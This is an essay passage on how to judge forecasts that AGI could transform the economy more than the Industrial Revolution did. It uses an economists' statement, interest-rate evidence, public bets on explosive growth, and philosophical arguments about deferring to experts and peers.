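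### What the signatories of "We Must Act Now" agreed to

In July 2026, many economists signed a statement that compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised it. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced it with more than 200 signatures, including sixteen from Nobel laureates. The total was approaching 2,000 within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, which prints the full text.

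The statement's first claim is that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". The second is that this "could" bring an economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution, but unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame", with risks such as job losses and opportunities such as higher living standards. The statement then calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the subject and build the institutions needed to steer AI toward benefiting society.

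The signatories include people who rarely agree. The Decoder lists Acemoglu, Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke among the laureates. Tyler Cowen and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see where AI is taking the economy* reports that the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who have long disagreed about how dangerous AI is, both signed. Fortune (2026), however, presents the statement mainly as an admission of how little economists know.

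The statement is easy to agree with because of the words "may" and "could". Suppose an economist thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will become radically more powerful within ten years, and a 30% chance that this would then cause a transformation larger than the Industrial Revolution. The combined chance is 9%. That economist could honestly sign the statement and still bet ten to one that the transformation will not happen. Signing is inconsistent only with the view that such a change is impossible or too unlikely to prepare for.

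Acemoglu's signature is the most surprising, because he estimated that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He explained on X that developers' focus on AGI is in effect "an agenda for displacing humans from meaningful work", and that he wanted people to redirect AI to complement workers. That concern is consistent with his estimate, since a technology can displace many workers without raising productivity much.

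John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and the statement's best-known critic, also accepted that "AI might have big effects". He objected to policymakers acting before they understood those effects, and was glad that nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. The public argument was therefore about regulation, and the statement's second sentence, the relevant one here, went largely unchallenged.

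The statement is good evidence that economists now treat an effect larger than the Industrial Revolution's as a serious possibility, but it doesn't show how likely they think it is. We also don't know how many economists declined to sign, or whether those who did objected to the forecast or the policy.

### What well-known forecasters expect

People who write about AI professionally tend to expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecasts to earlier dates. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

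The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to expect superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, also from November, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the review of explosive growth, expects progress to take longer. In a debate Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

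These forecasts are about dates and abilities, and when someone expects AGI is a poor guide to how large an effect they expect. Erdil is the most cautious of the three about timing, yet his review gives explosive growth about even odds once AGI exists. In a discussion at Epoch AI, he suggested comparing people's views by asking when they expect growth to exceed 5% for a couple of years in a row. The answer is more useful than a date for AGI because it depends on both AI's abilities and their economic effect.

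Forecasts of growth differ even more than forecasts of dates. Moll and Imas collected several from people who work on AI or write about it, to contrast with their own baseline. The economist Gad Levanon's forecast comes from EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026). The last column shows how long each growth rate would have to last to make people 6.6 times as rich as they would be with 2% growth, ignoring population changes.

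| Forecaster | Annual growth | Period | Years to match Britain's acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | Doublings, up to 100% | The 2030s | 3 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, essayist | Could be 30% or more | The coming decade | 8 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Could be 10–15% | Not given | 16–25 |
| Moll and Imas | 4–5% | Next 10–15 years | 65–97 |
| Gad Levanon | 3–4%, without a recession | To 2031 | 97–193 |

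Even the lowest of these rates would eventually match the Industrial Revolution's effect on British incomes. Levanon and Douglas both expect growth well above the recent average, so both forecasts are consistent with a large final effect. They differ by a factor of more than thirty in how soon it could happen. Amodei and Aschenbrenner spoke of what "could" happen, so their figures are possibilities and are only loosely comparable with the baselines below them.

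About 80% of each group surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought the world at the end of 2030 would look much like the world of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

### Why fast growth or extinction should raise interest rates

Investors have stronger reasons than survey respondents to think carefully, because they lose money when they are wrong. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a way to infer investors' expectations from real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in twenty years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, while people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save at all. Either expectation should raise real interest rates, because fewer people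 want to lend and more want to borrow.

A standard formula expresses this as

*r* = *ρ* + *δ* + *θ* × *g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is people's impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. The number *θ* measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. When *θ* is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who has become twice as rich.

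With *ρ* at 1%, *θ* at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected growth of 30%, it would be 31%. If growth stayed at 2% but people saw a 10% chance of extinction each year, it would be 13%. Real interest rates in rich countries have been far below those levels. Chow and his colleagues first published the argument in January 2023 and concluded that investors did not expect either outcome within about thirty years. They supported the formula with evidence that countries with faster expected growth tend to have higher real interest rates.

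Low rates are strong evidence against certainty and much weaker evidence against a modest probability. Consider a bond that pays one inflation-adjusted dollar in thirty years. If explosive growth arrives well before then, its owner will be so rich that the dollar is worth almost nothing to them. If humanity dies out, the dollar is worth nothing at all. But if neither happens, the bond is as valuable as ever. An investor who gives these extreme outcomes a combined probability *p* should therefore pay about *p* less for the bond, so that 1 + *r* rises by a factor of

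(1 − *p*)^(−1/30)

Starting from a real interest rate of 3%, this gives the following increases.

| Chance of explosive growth or extinction within the bond's life | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.8 points |
| 50% | 2.4 points |
| 90% | 8.2 points |

Long-term rates can move by 0.8 points because of government borrowing, central bank policy or changes in how much people save for retirement. Nobody could confidently distinguish the effect of a 20% chance of explosive growth from the effects of these other causes. So although bond prices show that investors are not confident of an extreme outcome, they are little help in working out whether investors put the chance at 5% or 20%.

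The test is also poor at detecting a slower change as large as the Industrial Revolution. Raising growth per person from 2% to 3% a year for two centuries would match Britain's acceleration, but under the formula, interest rates would rise by only one percentage point even if everyone were certain of it. Few bonds last longer than thirty years, so bond prices contain almost no information about effects that come later.

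Expected AI progress might not raise rates as the formula predicts for other reasons too. Workers who fear for their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. If most of the gains go to a few owners, the average saver will not expect to become rich. But companies that borrow to build data centres push rates up even if AI later disappoints. Perhaps few investors have thought seriously about AGI. Someone who believes the market is wrong can profit by borrowing for decades at today's rates, but may have to wait many years for prices to change. That person could run out of money first, and would never collect if humanity went extinct.

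### How bond yields moved when companies released new models

Looking at changes in rates over a few weeks avoids some of these problems, because savings habits and government debt do not usually change that fast. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined American bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after the releases and stayed lower for weeks, for ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected ones and corporate bonds. They should have risen if the releases had made explosive growth or extinction seem more likely.

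In a simple version of the formula above, lower yields mean that investors cut their growth forecasts or came to think extreme outcomes less likely. Investors may have expected even better models and been disappointed. A release might also have reassured them about extinction without changing their view of growth. Bond yields alone cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

The result is evidence of how investors' opinions changed, but not of how likely they considered explosive growth to begin with. If investors lowered their estimate of the chance of explosive growth from 10% to 8% after a release, yields would fall even though 8% is still a substantial chance. The sample also covers only two years, in which inflation and central bank decisions moved yields a great deal and could have coincided with some of the releases. Models from that period were much less capable than those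 of 2026, so investors might respond differently now.

Share prices are a less reliable guide than bonds. Fast growth would raise companies' future profits, but higher interest rates would reduce what those profits are worth today, and the two effects could roughly cancel out. AI companies can also become more valuable by taking business from other firms, without making the whole economy much larger. Companies' spending on AI shows that they expect large revenues. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) reports that productivity might have to nearly triple to justify about a trillion dollars of this spending. The article leaves open whether that will happen or the companies are wasting money on a historic scale.

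### Bets on explosive growth

A few people have bet on the question. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out an agreement made in August between two groups that include the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time before the end of 2033. The bet uses the previous peak so that an ordinary recovery from a recession doesn't count. It counts only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

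MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 in total against $240,000 from Moll and one other person. At these four-to-one odds, the bet is fair if the chance of such growth is 20%. MacAskill's side presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll's thinks it is lower, but either could be far from 20%, since Moll would accept the same terms whether he believed the chance was 15% or one in a thousand.

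EconoTimes reported that by November Patel had joined MacAskill's side and Robin Hanson supported Moll's. Hanson had suggested in 2000 that the economy might one day double in weeks, so a person can take explosive growth seriously and still doubt that it will begin by 2033. EconoTimes gives Moll's possible loss as $80,000, twice the amount in the August agreement, which would fit a second bet with Patel on the same terms.

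The bet tests the speed of growth over seven years, not its total effect. If output per person grew by 14% every year until the end of 2033, Americans would be about two and a half times as rich and MacAskill would still lose. He would win if output per person rose by 15% in a single year and then never grew again, a tiny change compared with the Industrial Revolution. The bet also doesn't assume that AGI exists, so Moll could win because AGI doesn't arrive until 2040.

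Two older bets allow more time. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if world output or energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30% in any year before 2043. Including energy use reduces the risk of missing growth that official output statistics don't capture. The economist Bryan Caplan's bet with Holden Karnofsky comes closer to measuring total change. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky expects AI to alter the world economy dramatically, for better or worse, while Caplan thinks it will take decades to have its full effect, like electricity or the internet. One way Karnofsky can win $5,000 is if world output reaches four times an agreed level by the end of 2044. Growth of about 7% a year for twenty years would achieve that, so he could win without explosive growth.

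Bets are some evidence of how strongly people hold their views, but the amounts are small and the participants chose each other. Bets also share a weakness with bond prices, because someone who wins a bet on explosive growth will probably be much richer by then and have less use for the money. That person may therefore demand better odds than their beliefs justify. MacAskill partly avoids this by having his winnings go to charity. A bet on extinction is harder to arrange, unless the person who fears it is paid in advance and promises to repay more if everyone survives.

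## The case for and against deferring to others

Suppose someone has studied the arguments and thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI would change the world less than the Industrial Revolution did. They then learn that another person, who knows just as much about the subject, puts it at 30%. Some philosophers think both should move to about 50%. Others think that whoever judged the evidence better may stay much closer to their original figure.

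Modest epistemology is the position that one should usually adopt the view that comparably informed people hold on balance, and give one's own reasoning no special weight. People with a minority view, such as AI risk researchers who expect AGI to have a fairly small effect, would have to change their views the most if they followed it.

### Why ideal reasoners cannot agree to disagree

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people's probabilities for an event must be equal if three conditions hold:

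- They have the same prior, meaning that they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information.
- They both revise their probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for taking account of new evidence.
- Their current probabilities are common knowledge. Each knows the other's figure, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

To prove this, suppose two people have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that one's probability is now 70% and the other's is 30%. An outsider with the same prior, who knows only what is common knowledge, can't tell what private evidence the first person has, but knows that it led to 70%. The average of possibilities that all give 70% is 70%, so the outsider would also say 70%. By the same reasoning about the second person, the outsider would say 30%. The outsider can't give both answers, so the two people's probabilities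 can't differ if they are common knowledge.

Under the theorem, the estimate people agree on need not be the average of their starting estimates. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis 2017) gives an example from the software developer Hal Finney. Two people each see a different one of two tossed coins. Both coins are heads, so each person reports a 50% chance that both are heads. Anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero, so each can work out that the other saw heads. Both should then move to 100%, although the average of their reports was 50%.

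Real people rarely meet Aumann's conditions. Two forecasters may start with different priors about how often economic growth changes speed, in which case the theorem does not imply that they will ever agree about AGI. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the result to weaker assumptions, under which a lasting disagreement between people with the same prior still means that someone has made a mistake, but the result does not identify who.

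### Splitting the difference with an equal

Philosophers have mostly studied disagreements between people who make mistakes. They ask what people should do when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone they would have judged about as likely as themselves to be right on the question before learning that person's answer. Kelly traces the term to the philosopher Gary Gutting, who applied it to people of similar intelligence, honesty and thoroughness. Kelly also requires peers to have seen the same evidence and arguments.

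The best-known example comes from Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*. Five friends split a restaurant bill equally and add a 20% tip. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One is highly confident that each person owes $43, and the other is just as confident that it is $45. They have done this many times before, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is more tired or has drunk more wine. Christensen thinks that both should now consider the two answers about equally likely.

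Some people would rather say that both diners, or both sides of a harder dispute, can reasonably keep their own opinions. Christensen replies with an example of two doctors who have examined the same patient and are considering two possible diagnoses. The first doctor is 65% confident in the diagnosis that calls for an extremely painful treatment, and the second is 65% confident in the other. It would be strange for the first doctor to say that the second's view is just as well supported and then prescribe the painful treatment anyway.

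This reply assumes that the evidence supports only one level of confidence. Thomas Kelly thinks two people could sometimes hold slightly different probabilities and both be fully reasonable, so neither would have to change. Christensen once thought that the case for moving towards a peer's view was closely tied to this question, but he later said in an interview with 3:16 that he had come to see the two as largely separate.

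Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) defends what he calls the equal weight view with an argument about track records. In his example, two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn which horses won. At the start, one friend considers the other an equally good judge. If that friend were entitled to be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements he could conclude that he had probably been right in about 70 of them. He would have strong evidence that he was the better judge without checking a single result, which is absurd.

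Under the equal weight view, people can still dismiss an answer that seems ridiculous. If one diner says that each share of a modest meal is $28 and the other says $280, the first can reasonably think the second has made a mistake. Elga's explanation is that the first diner would have expected beforehand to be right half the time in ordinary disagreements, but much more often when the other person's answer seemed ridiculous. His rule is that people's confidence in their answer after a disagreement should match how likely they would have thought they were to be right in those circumstances, before thinking the question through.

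Elga uses the same rule to answer the worry that nobody could hold a firm opinion on a controversial subject. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and about related questions, such as whether people have souls and what rights are. Ann thinks Beth is wrong on most of these questions, so she would expect Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and does not count her as a peer on the subject.

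This makes the equal weight view easier to accept, but also much weaker. Beth can dismiss Ann for the same reason, and if Ann is wrong about all the related questions, the rule will not help Ann find out. In the same way, someone who expects robots to stay expensive could discount everyone who expects them to become cheap, and would then find that most of the remaining peers agree that AGI's effect will be small.

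### Deferring to many people

Lewis defends a stronger form of modesty. He argues that people should nearly always give their own view no more weight than any peer's, and less than an expert's. He imagines Adam, who thinks there is an 80% chance that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, who thinks the chance is 40%. An outsider who knows only these estimates and that the two are equally good at identifying trees would do best to say 60%. Adam and Beatrice also know that they are equally good, and the right answer doesn't depend on which of them is answering, so Lewis thinks they should say 60% too.

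Lewis argues that Adam's 80% already includes what he knows about the shape of the leaves, so averaging the two figures does not ignore that evidence. If Adam then moved the average back towards 80% because of the leaves, he would count the same evidence twice.

The case for modesty becomes stronger as more people give their views. If people's errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, the typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of people, so the average of a hundred guesses is ten times as accurate as a single guess. Averaging helps much less if people tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two experts had a correlation of 0.25, the average guess of 339 experts, the number on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, would be about as accurate as that of four independent experts.

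On most subjects, some people also know far more than an interested amateur. Lewis compares an amateur's opinion to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, because the sundial adds nothing once one has read the clock. He advises finding the people most likely to know the answer, adopting their view if they agree, and having little confidence in any answer if they do not.

People often believe they know an argument that refutes the experts. Lewis gives the example of a student who learns in an introductory course that a minimum wage must destroy jobs, and then finds that economists are divided about it. The economists all know the introductory argument, so the student has probably missed something. But experts may not have considered a new argument, so Lewis recommends showing it to them and judging its strength by whether they change their minds.

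Simply knowing about bottlenecks, or about the feedback between research and output, is a poor reason to think that one understands the subject better than the people who disagree. The economists who model explosive growth already build bottlenecks into their equations, even though a newcomer might think bottlenecks make such growth impossible. Many economists who expect growth of 4% also know about that feedback.

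Lewis's most useful proposal is that people keep two probabilities. One is their own impression, which he calls their credence "by my lights", and the other is what they believe all things considered, after allowing for what others think. In the example at the start of this section, the first person's impression would stay at 70%, while their considered belief might be 50%.

Keeping people's own impressions separate from opinions they have already adjusted towards others' views prevents double counting. Suppose Adam's impression is 80%, and Beatrice's and Charlie's are both 40%. The average is about 53%. But if Beatrice first averages her view with Adam's, she will report 60%. Charlie will then average 80%, 60% and 40%, and get 60%, because he has counted Adam's opinion one and a half times. If Beatrice had reported her impression, Charlie would have got about 53%.

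### Whether the evidence itself still counts

Kelly accepts that disagreement is a reason to change one's mind, but denies that peers must always meet halfway. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* he describes two peers who have studied the same evidence. One gives a hypothesis a 20% chance, which is what the evidence supports, and the other gives it 80% because of a mistake. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, and the answer would be the same if the evidence had supported 80%. Kelly finds it implausible that the evidence stops mattering once both people have stated their opinions.

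He also describes a case where both peers are wrong in the same direction. The evidence supports 30% confidence, but one of them is 70% confident and the other is 90% confident. They meet and settle on the average, 80%. Their evidence is as weak as it was before, yet under the equal weight view it is now reasonable for them to be 80% confident, although neither was reasonable before they met.

Kelly's alternative, which he calls the total evidence view, is that people should weigh the original evidence together with others' conclusions about it. He compares opinions to other kinds of evidence. If a rain-predicting machine and a colleague are each right 70% of the time, there is no obvious reason why the colleague's forecast should override everything else a forecaster knows when the machine's would not.

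In an earlier paper, Kelly gave peers' opinions a smaller role. He now thinks that even a person who has reasoned perfectly should usually become less confident when others disagree. He imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof of an important conjecture and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently says it is faulty. The mathematician should no longer be practically certain that the proof is correct, because people can't always tell when they have reasoned well. As more independent peers weigh in, their opinions count for more and the original evidence for less. With enough peers, Kelly's view gives almost the same answer as the equal weight view.

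A modest person can reply that Kelly's view is hard to apply. It allows the peer who judged the evidence correctly to move less, but each peer thinks they are the one who did. The one who made the mistake will feel just as entitled to stay near 80% as the other does to stay near 20%. Elga's horse races raise the same problem, since neither friend can tell who judged better just by comparing their answers.

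But Kelly can explain why people with strong evidence should sometimes stay confident when others disagree. Someone with a valid proof, which is about the strongest evidence there is, should not drop to 50% confidence because one colleague doubts it. The evidence on how much AGI would change the world is much weaker than a proof. It consists of models of conditions that no economy has experienced, a few historical cases, and data on weaker AI. So even on Kelly's view, other informed people's opinions should count for a lot here, to the extent that they formed them independently.

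### Choosing whom to trust

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, argues against modest epistemology in his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He says that nobody can defer to others without first using their own judgement to decide whose opinions count.

Yudkowsky's example is belief in God. Most people believe, so someone who gave everyone's opinion equal weight would have to think that God probably exists. A modest atheist could give extra weight to leading scientists, few of whom are religious, but a believer could likewise give extra weight to priests, because each thinks they have identified the real experts. Yudkowsky concludes that modest people also trust their own reasoning at some point, and that they have no principled way to forbid others from doing so.

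Lewis accepts that modesty needs a starting point. He compares modesty to using scientific instruments, which people first had to check with their own senses but now reveal far more than our senses could. Similarly, someone can begin with rough ideas about who is reliable and revise them later. On religion, Lewis gives less weight to the majority because most people do not form their religious beliefs independently. He also discounts the many believers among philosophers of religion, since believers are more likely to choose that field. He ends up with about a 10% chance that God exists.

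Those adjustments are reasonable, but a believer could dispute each one. Lewis admits that deciding which experts to trust can become "increasingly insider-view-esque". He gives an example from the early 1940s, when experts on explosives would probably have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists working on the atomic bomb knew otherwise. A modest outsider would have had to recognise that the question was more about physics than about explosives.

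Lewis suggests dividing such questions into parts. Astronomers once dismissed space travel. They agreed with rocket scientists about how much acceleration a spacecraft needed, but were wrong about whether an engine could produce it, a question outside their field. Similarly, a person could defer to economists on what would happen if machines did most work, and to engineers on whether machines could do it. They would still have to use their own judgement to divide the question and combine the answers.

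Selective deference can also bias a forecast. Suppose a forecaster takes a 50% chance of AGI by some date from a survey. Most people they respect think that AGI, if it arrived, would have a 90% chance of matching the Industrial Revolution's impact, but the forecaster thinks the chance is 40%. If they defer on both questions, the chance of AGI with such an impact is 45%. If they defer only on the date, it is 20%. Choosing to defer on only one question more than halves the result, and the forecaster could easily have made that choice because the lower figure seemed right to them.

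Someone who favours deferring can answer that selective deference is a reason to defer more consistently, for example by deciding which questions to defer on, and to whom, before looking at the answers. People who rely on their own judgement can be selective too, by trusting experts who agree with them and finding faults in the rest.

Yudkowsky also objects to the argument that nobody should trust their own reasoning because cranks trust theirs too. He uses dreaming as an analogy, since most dreamers don't know they are dreaming. If people spend a third of their time asleep and always believe they are awake, that belief is false a third of the time. But someone reading a book in daylight should not conclude there is a one in three chance they are asleep, because they have more evidence than their belief that they are awake.

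Lewis would allow people to use extra information about their own reliability if they judged others by the same standard. Ten years of accurate predictions about AI progress would be a good reason for someone to give their own view more weight, but feeling certain would not, because people who turn out to be wrong often feel certain too.

### When experts have little reason to be right

Yudkowsky also argues, more practically, that experts deserve deference only where something rewards them for being right or corrects them when they are wrong. He thinks short-term share prices come closest to meeting this condition. Thousands of skilled people study them with large computers, and anyone who finds an error can make money by trading on it, which also removes the error. So an amateur who thinks a large company's shares are obviously 5% too cheap is almost certainly mistaken.

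He contrasts this with the Bank of Japan, which he believed was creating too little money, costing the country trillions of dollars in lost output. Its governors earned no bonus if the economy grew faster. Outside investors had no power to change the policy, and they could not profit from knowing it was bad because share prices already reflected that. The mistake could therefore last for years even though many people had noticed it. The bank changed its policy in 2013 under a new governor, and Yudkowsky points out that inflation-adjusted output had been falling but then grew by 2.3%.

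This episode is weaker evidence against modesty than it seems. A single rise in growth can have many causes. As Yudkowsky acknowledges, Nobel laureates in economics had also criticised the bank's policy, so a modest person who asked economists in general, instead of the bank's governors, might have reached his conclusion.

Lewis's main reply to people who criticize experts is to ask "How are you better?" If political bias distorts economics, it probably distorts amateur economics too, and professionals still know more. Bad incentives also seldom make experts less accurate than chance. A drug company wants evidence that its drug works whether or not it does, but such evidence is easier to get if the drug works. In Lewis's experience, even the most successful contrarians are wrong more often than right, though they do better than chance.

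Yudkowsky himself warns in *Living in an inadequate world*, a chapter of the same book, that careless people who look for reasons to dismiss experts will always find them, whether or not the experts are at fault. He also defers to particular people. After he turned out to be wrong in a long disagreement with a colleague about how to teach reasoning, he became much more hesitant to disagree with her once she had heard his arguments.

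Experts of every kind have weak incentives to forecast the effects of AGI accurately. An economist who predicts in 2026 that growth will stay below 4% until 2050 will probably have retired before anyone can check, and so will an AI researcher who predicts explosive growth by then. Neither has made the same forecast many times and learned from the results. This is a reason to trust them less than weather forecasters, but it doesn't justify amateurs in trusting their own opinions more, since they have had no better feedback.

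### Whether modesty defeats itself

Most philosophers who study disagreement do not accept strong forms of modesty. Weatherson (2013), in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, argues that this is a serious problem for the equal weight view, because its supporters have peers who reject it and so, under the view itself, should become less confident in it. If a supporter is 90% confident and an equally qualified critic is 10% confident, the supporter should drop to 50%, or lower if critics outnumber supporters.

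Lewis replies that some critics may mean only that people are entitled to keep their opinions, and might still agree that modest people are more accurate on average. He adds that many other theories also run into trouble when applied to themselves. Even if the argument showed that nobody should believe in modesty, he argues, modesty could still be the most accurate policy. He suggests being modest about everything except modesty itself, and admits that this is inelegant.

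The exemption looks arbitrary, because the nature of rational belief is the kind of difficult question on which Lewis usually tells people to defer. But the objection does little to help someone who wants to ignore other people's views altogether. Few philosophers think disagreement never matters, so deferring to philosophers about disagreement would still mean giving peers' opinions some weight. Someone unsure how much weight to give them could move part of the way, for instance from 70% to 55% rather than all the way to 50%. Lewis points out that this compromise can face the same problem, since peers will also disagree about how far to move.

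### Which past cases to compare

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors introduced the outside view as a way to learn from past cases, not from other people's opinions. Kahneman had once worked with a team that was writing a school course and expected to finish in about two years. He asked a colleague how long similar teams had taken. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed at least seven years. Kahneman's team had relied on its inside view, and it took eight years to finish.

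The method depends on having a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to the new one. School courses are fairly alike, but a reference class for AGI is much harder to find, and different choices give very different answers about whether AGI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

| Reference class | Some of its members | Share that matched the Industrial Revolution |
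|---|---|---|
| New technologies | Zips, antibiotics, jet engines | Far below 1% |
| General-purpose technologies | Steam power, electricity, computers | Perhaps one or two in twenty |
| Changes in the mode of growth | Farming, industry | All, if one counts the proportional rise in growth |

The figures are rough, and the last row has only one independent case, because the Industrial Revolution can't be evidence of how often things match it. But the choice of row clearly affects the answer more than any detail within it. Suppose someone is 60% confident that AGI belongs with the general-purpose technologies, where the chance of matching the Industrial Revolution is 5%, and 40% confident that it would change the mode of growth, where the chance is nearly 100%. Their overall estimate is about 43%, and almost all of it comes from the 40%. To settle on that 40%, they have to judge whether AGI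 would replace human labour and feed its output back into more machines, which takes the kind of detailed reasoning that the outside view was supposed to avoid.

Choosing the class "changes in the mode of growth" also comes close to assuming the conclusion, since a technology belongs in it only if it had an enormous effect. Choosing "new technologies" leaves out the fact that AGI, unlike a zip, could invent other technologies. None of the general-purpose technologies in the middle row, which may look like a sensible compromise, could do nearly all intellectual work.

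Yudkowsky proposes calling a comparison an outside view only if the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from each other. Otherwise, it is just an analogy. Comparing the course-writing team to similar teams passes this test. Comparing AGI to electricity and computers fails it, and comparing AGI to farming and industry arguably does too. An analogy can still be useful, but it doesn't have the record of success that Kahneman's method has with ordinary projects.

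Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later helped write "AI 2027", complained that people had come to use "outside view" for many different methods. He had heard it applied to using reference classes, extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models, adjusting for a suspected bias, and rejecting an idea because it sounded strange. He had even heard people call the same forecast of AI progress an inside view and an outside view. Kokotajlo feared that the shared label gave weak methods the good reputation of reference classes, and he recommended that people drop the phrase and name the method they were using.

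Dropping the phrase "the outside view" may be unnecessary, but his complaint about it applies directly to AGI. Someone who says that the outside view favours a small effect could mean that most technologies have small effects, that growth has been steady for 150 years, that many economists expect moderate growth, or that explosive growth sounds absurd. Only the third defers to others, and any of the four could be wrong while the others are right. Even extending a trend can give opposite results, since the last 150 years of American data suggest steady growth, while Roodman's series for the last 12,000 years suggests acceleration. It is clearer to speak of "an outside view" and say which one.

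### Why someone has to form an opinion

If everyone deferred, nobody would produce the opinions to defer to. A commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* illustrated the problem with a simulation in which people guess a cow's weight one after another. Each person combines their own observation with the average of the guesses so far. The more they rely on that average, the more slowly the group approaches the true weight.

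We can calculate the size of this effect if we assume that the first person simply reports what they see. With no deference, the average of 100 guesses has about 10% of one person's typical error. If everyone gives half the weight to the earlier guesses, this rises to about 15%. If they give them 90% of the weight, it rises to about 66%, because the average stays close to the first few guesses. Each later guesser is more accurate than if they relied only on their own eyes, but their deference makes the group's average much less accurate.

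Lewis's distinction between impressions and considered beliefs solves most of this problem. If all 100 people announce what they see and then privately believe the average, everyone ends up with a tenth of the original error. A survey of experts on AGI would likewise be more informative if it recorded both each expert's own impression and their considered belief. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether 300 similar answers come from 300 separate judgements or from a few influential essays.

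People can also act on an impression they do not fully believe. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks researchers should reach their own conclusions about economic models regardless of the consensus. But Sumner also thinks a researcher who became dictator should carry out the consensus policy, because an outside observer would have no reason to prefer the researcher's view to a rival's. A researcher can also be right to keep working on an unpopular theory that they think is probably wrong, since the field gains if it turns out to be true and loses little if it does not.

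Lewis concedes that this may be hard in practice, because few people want to spend years on an idea they expect to fail. Some overconfidence might even help research, though he regards it as a drawback that others should try to limit.

The person whose own impression is that AGI has a 70% chance of having a smaller effect than the Industrial Revolution could therefore spend a career investigating why robots might stay expensive, and argue in public that the effect would be smaller. But if they settled on 50% after hearing what others think, they should use 50% when placing a bet or advising a government.

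## Whose judgement has been right so far

Anyone who wants to defer to experts on AGI first has to decide who the experts are. AI researchers know how current systems work and where they fail. Economists know how growth responds when an input becomes cheap, historians know how earlier transitions unfolded, and good forecasters know how confident to be. But nobody has seen AGI, so all of them have to extrapolate from what they know.

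Technical knowledge may be less useful for answering this question than it seems. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people disagree about whether AGI would transform society mainly because they hold different beliefs about history and technology in general. People differ on whether machines can be intelligent at all, how far ahead anyone can predict technology, and whether progress keeps accelerating or levels off. Knowing how to train a neural network does little to show whether progress will keep accelerating. Fisher and Severini therefore want to count a wider range of people as experts. The main surveys have done little to widen that range, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panels have no separate group of historians.

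Economists may have blind spots of their own. A forum post, *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, argues that economists have one set of intuitions about labour and another about capital, and that AGI fits neither. In the comments, an economics professor agreed that colleagues usually assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool that people use. Another commenter thought that economists' scepticism about grandiose claims makes them more accurate on average. The post's criticism hardly applies to Restrepo or Charles Jones, who have modelled economies where machines do every task. Economists who have modelled full automation deserve more deference on its effects than those who have not.

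### Who ends up giving an opinion

In August 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted that AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster" (quoted by Murphy and colleagues). Hassabis knows the technology as well as anyone, but his company sells it, and people who work at AI companies gain if investors and customers expect large effects. Many of them probably took the job because they already thought AI would matter a lot. If most people who expect a small effect work elsewhere, agreement inside the companies is weak evidence of a large effect, even if everyone there is honest.

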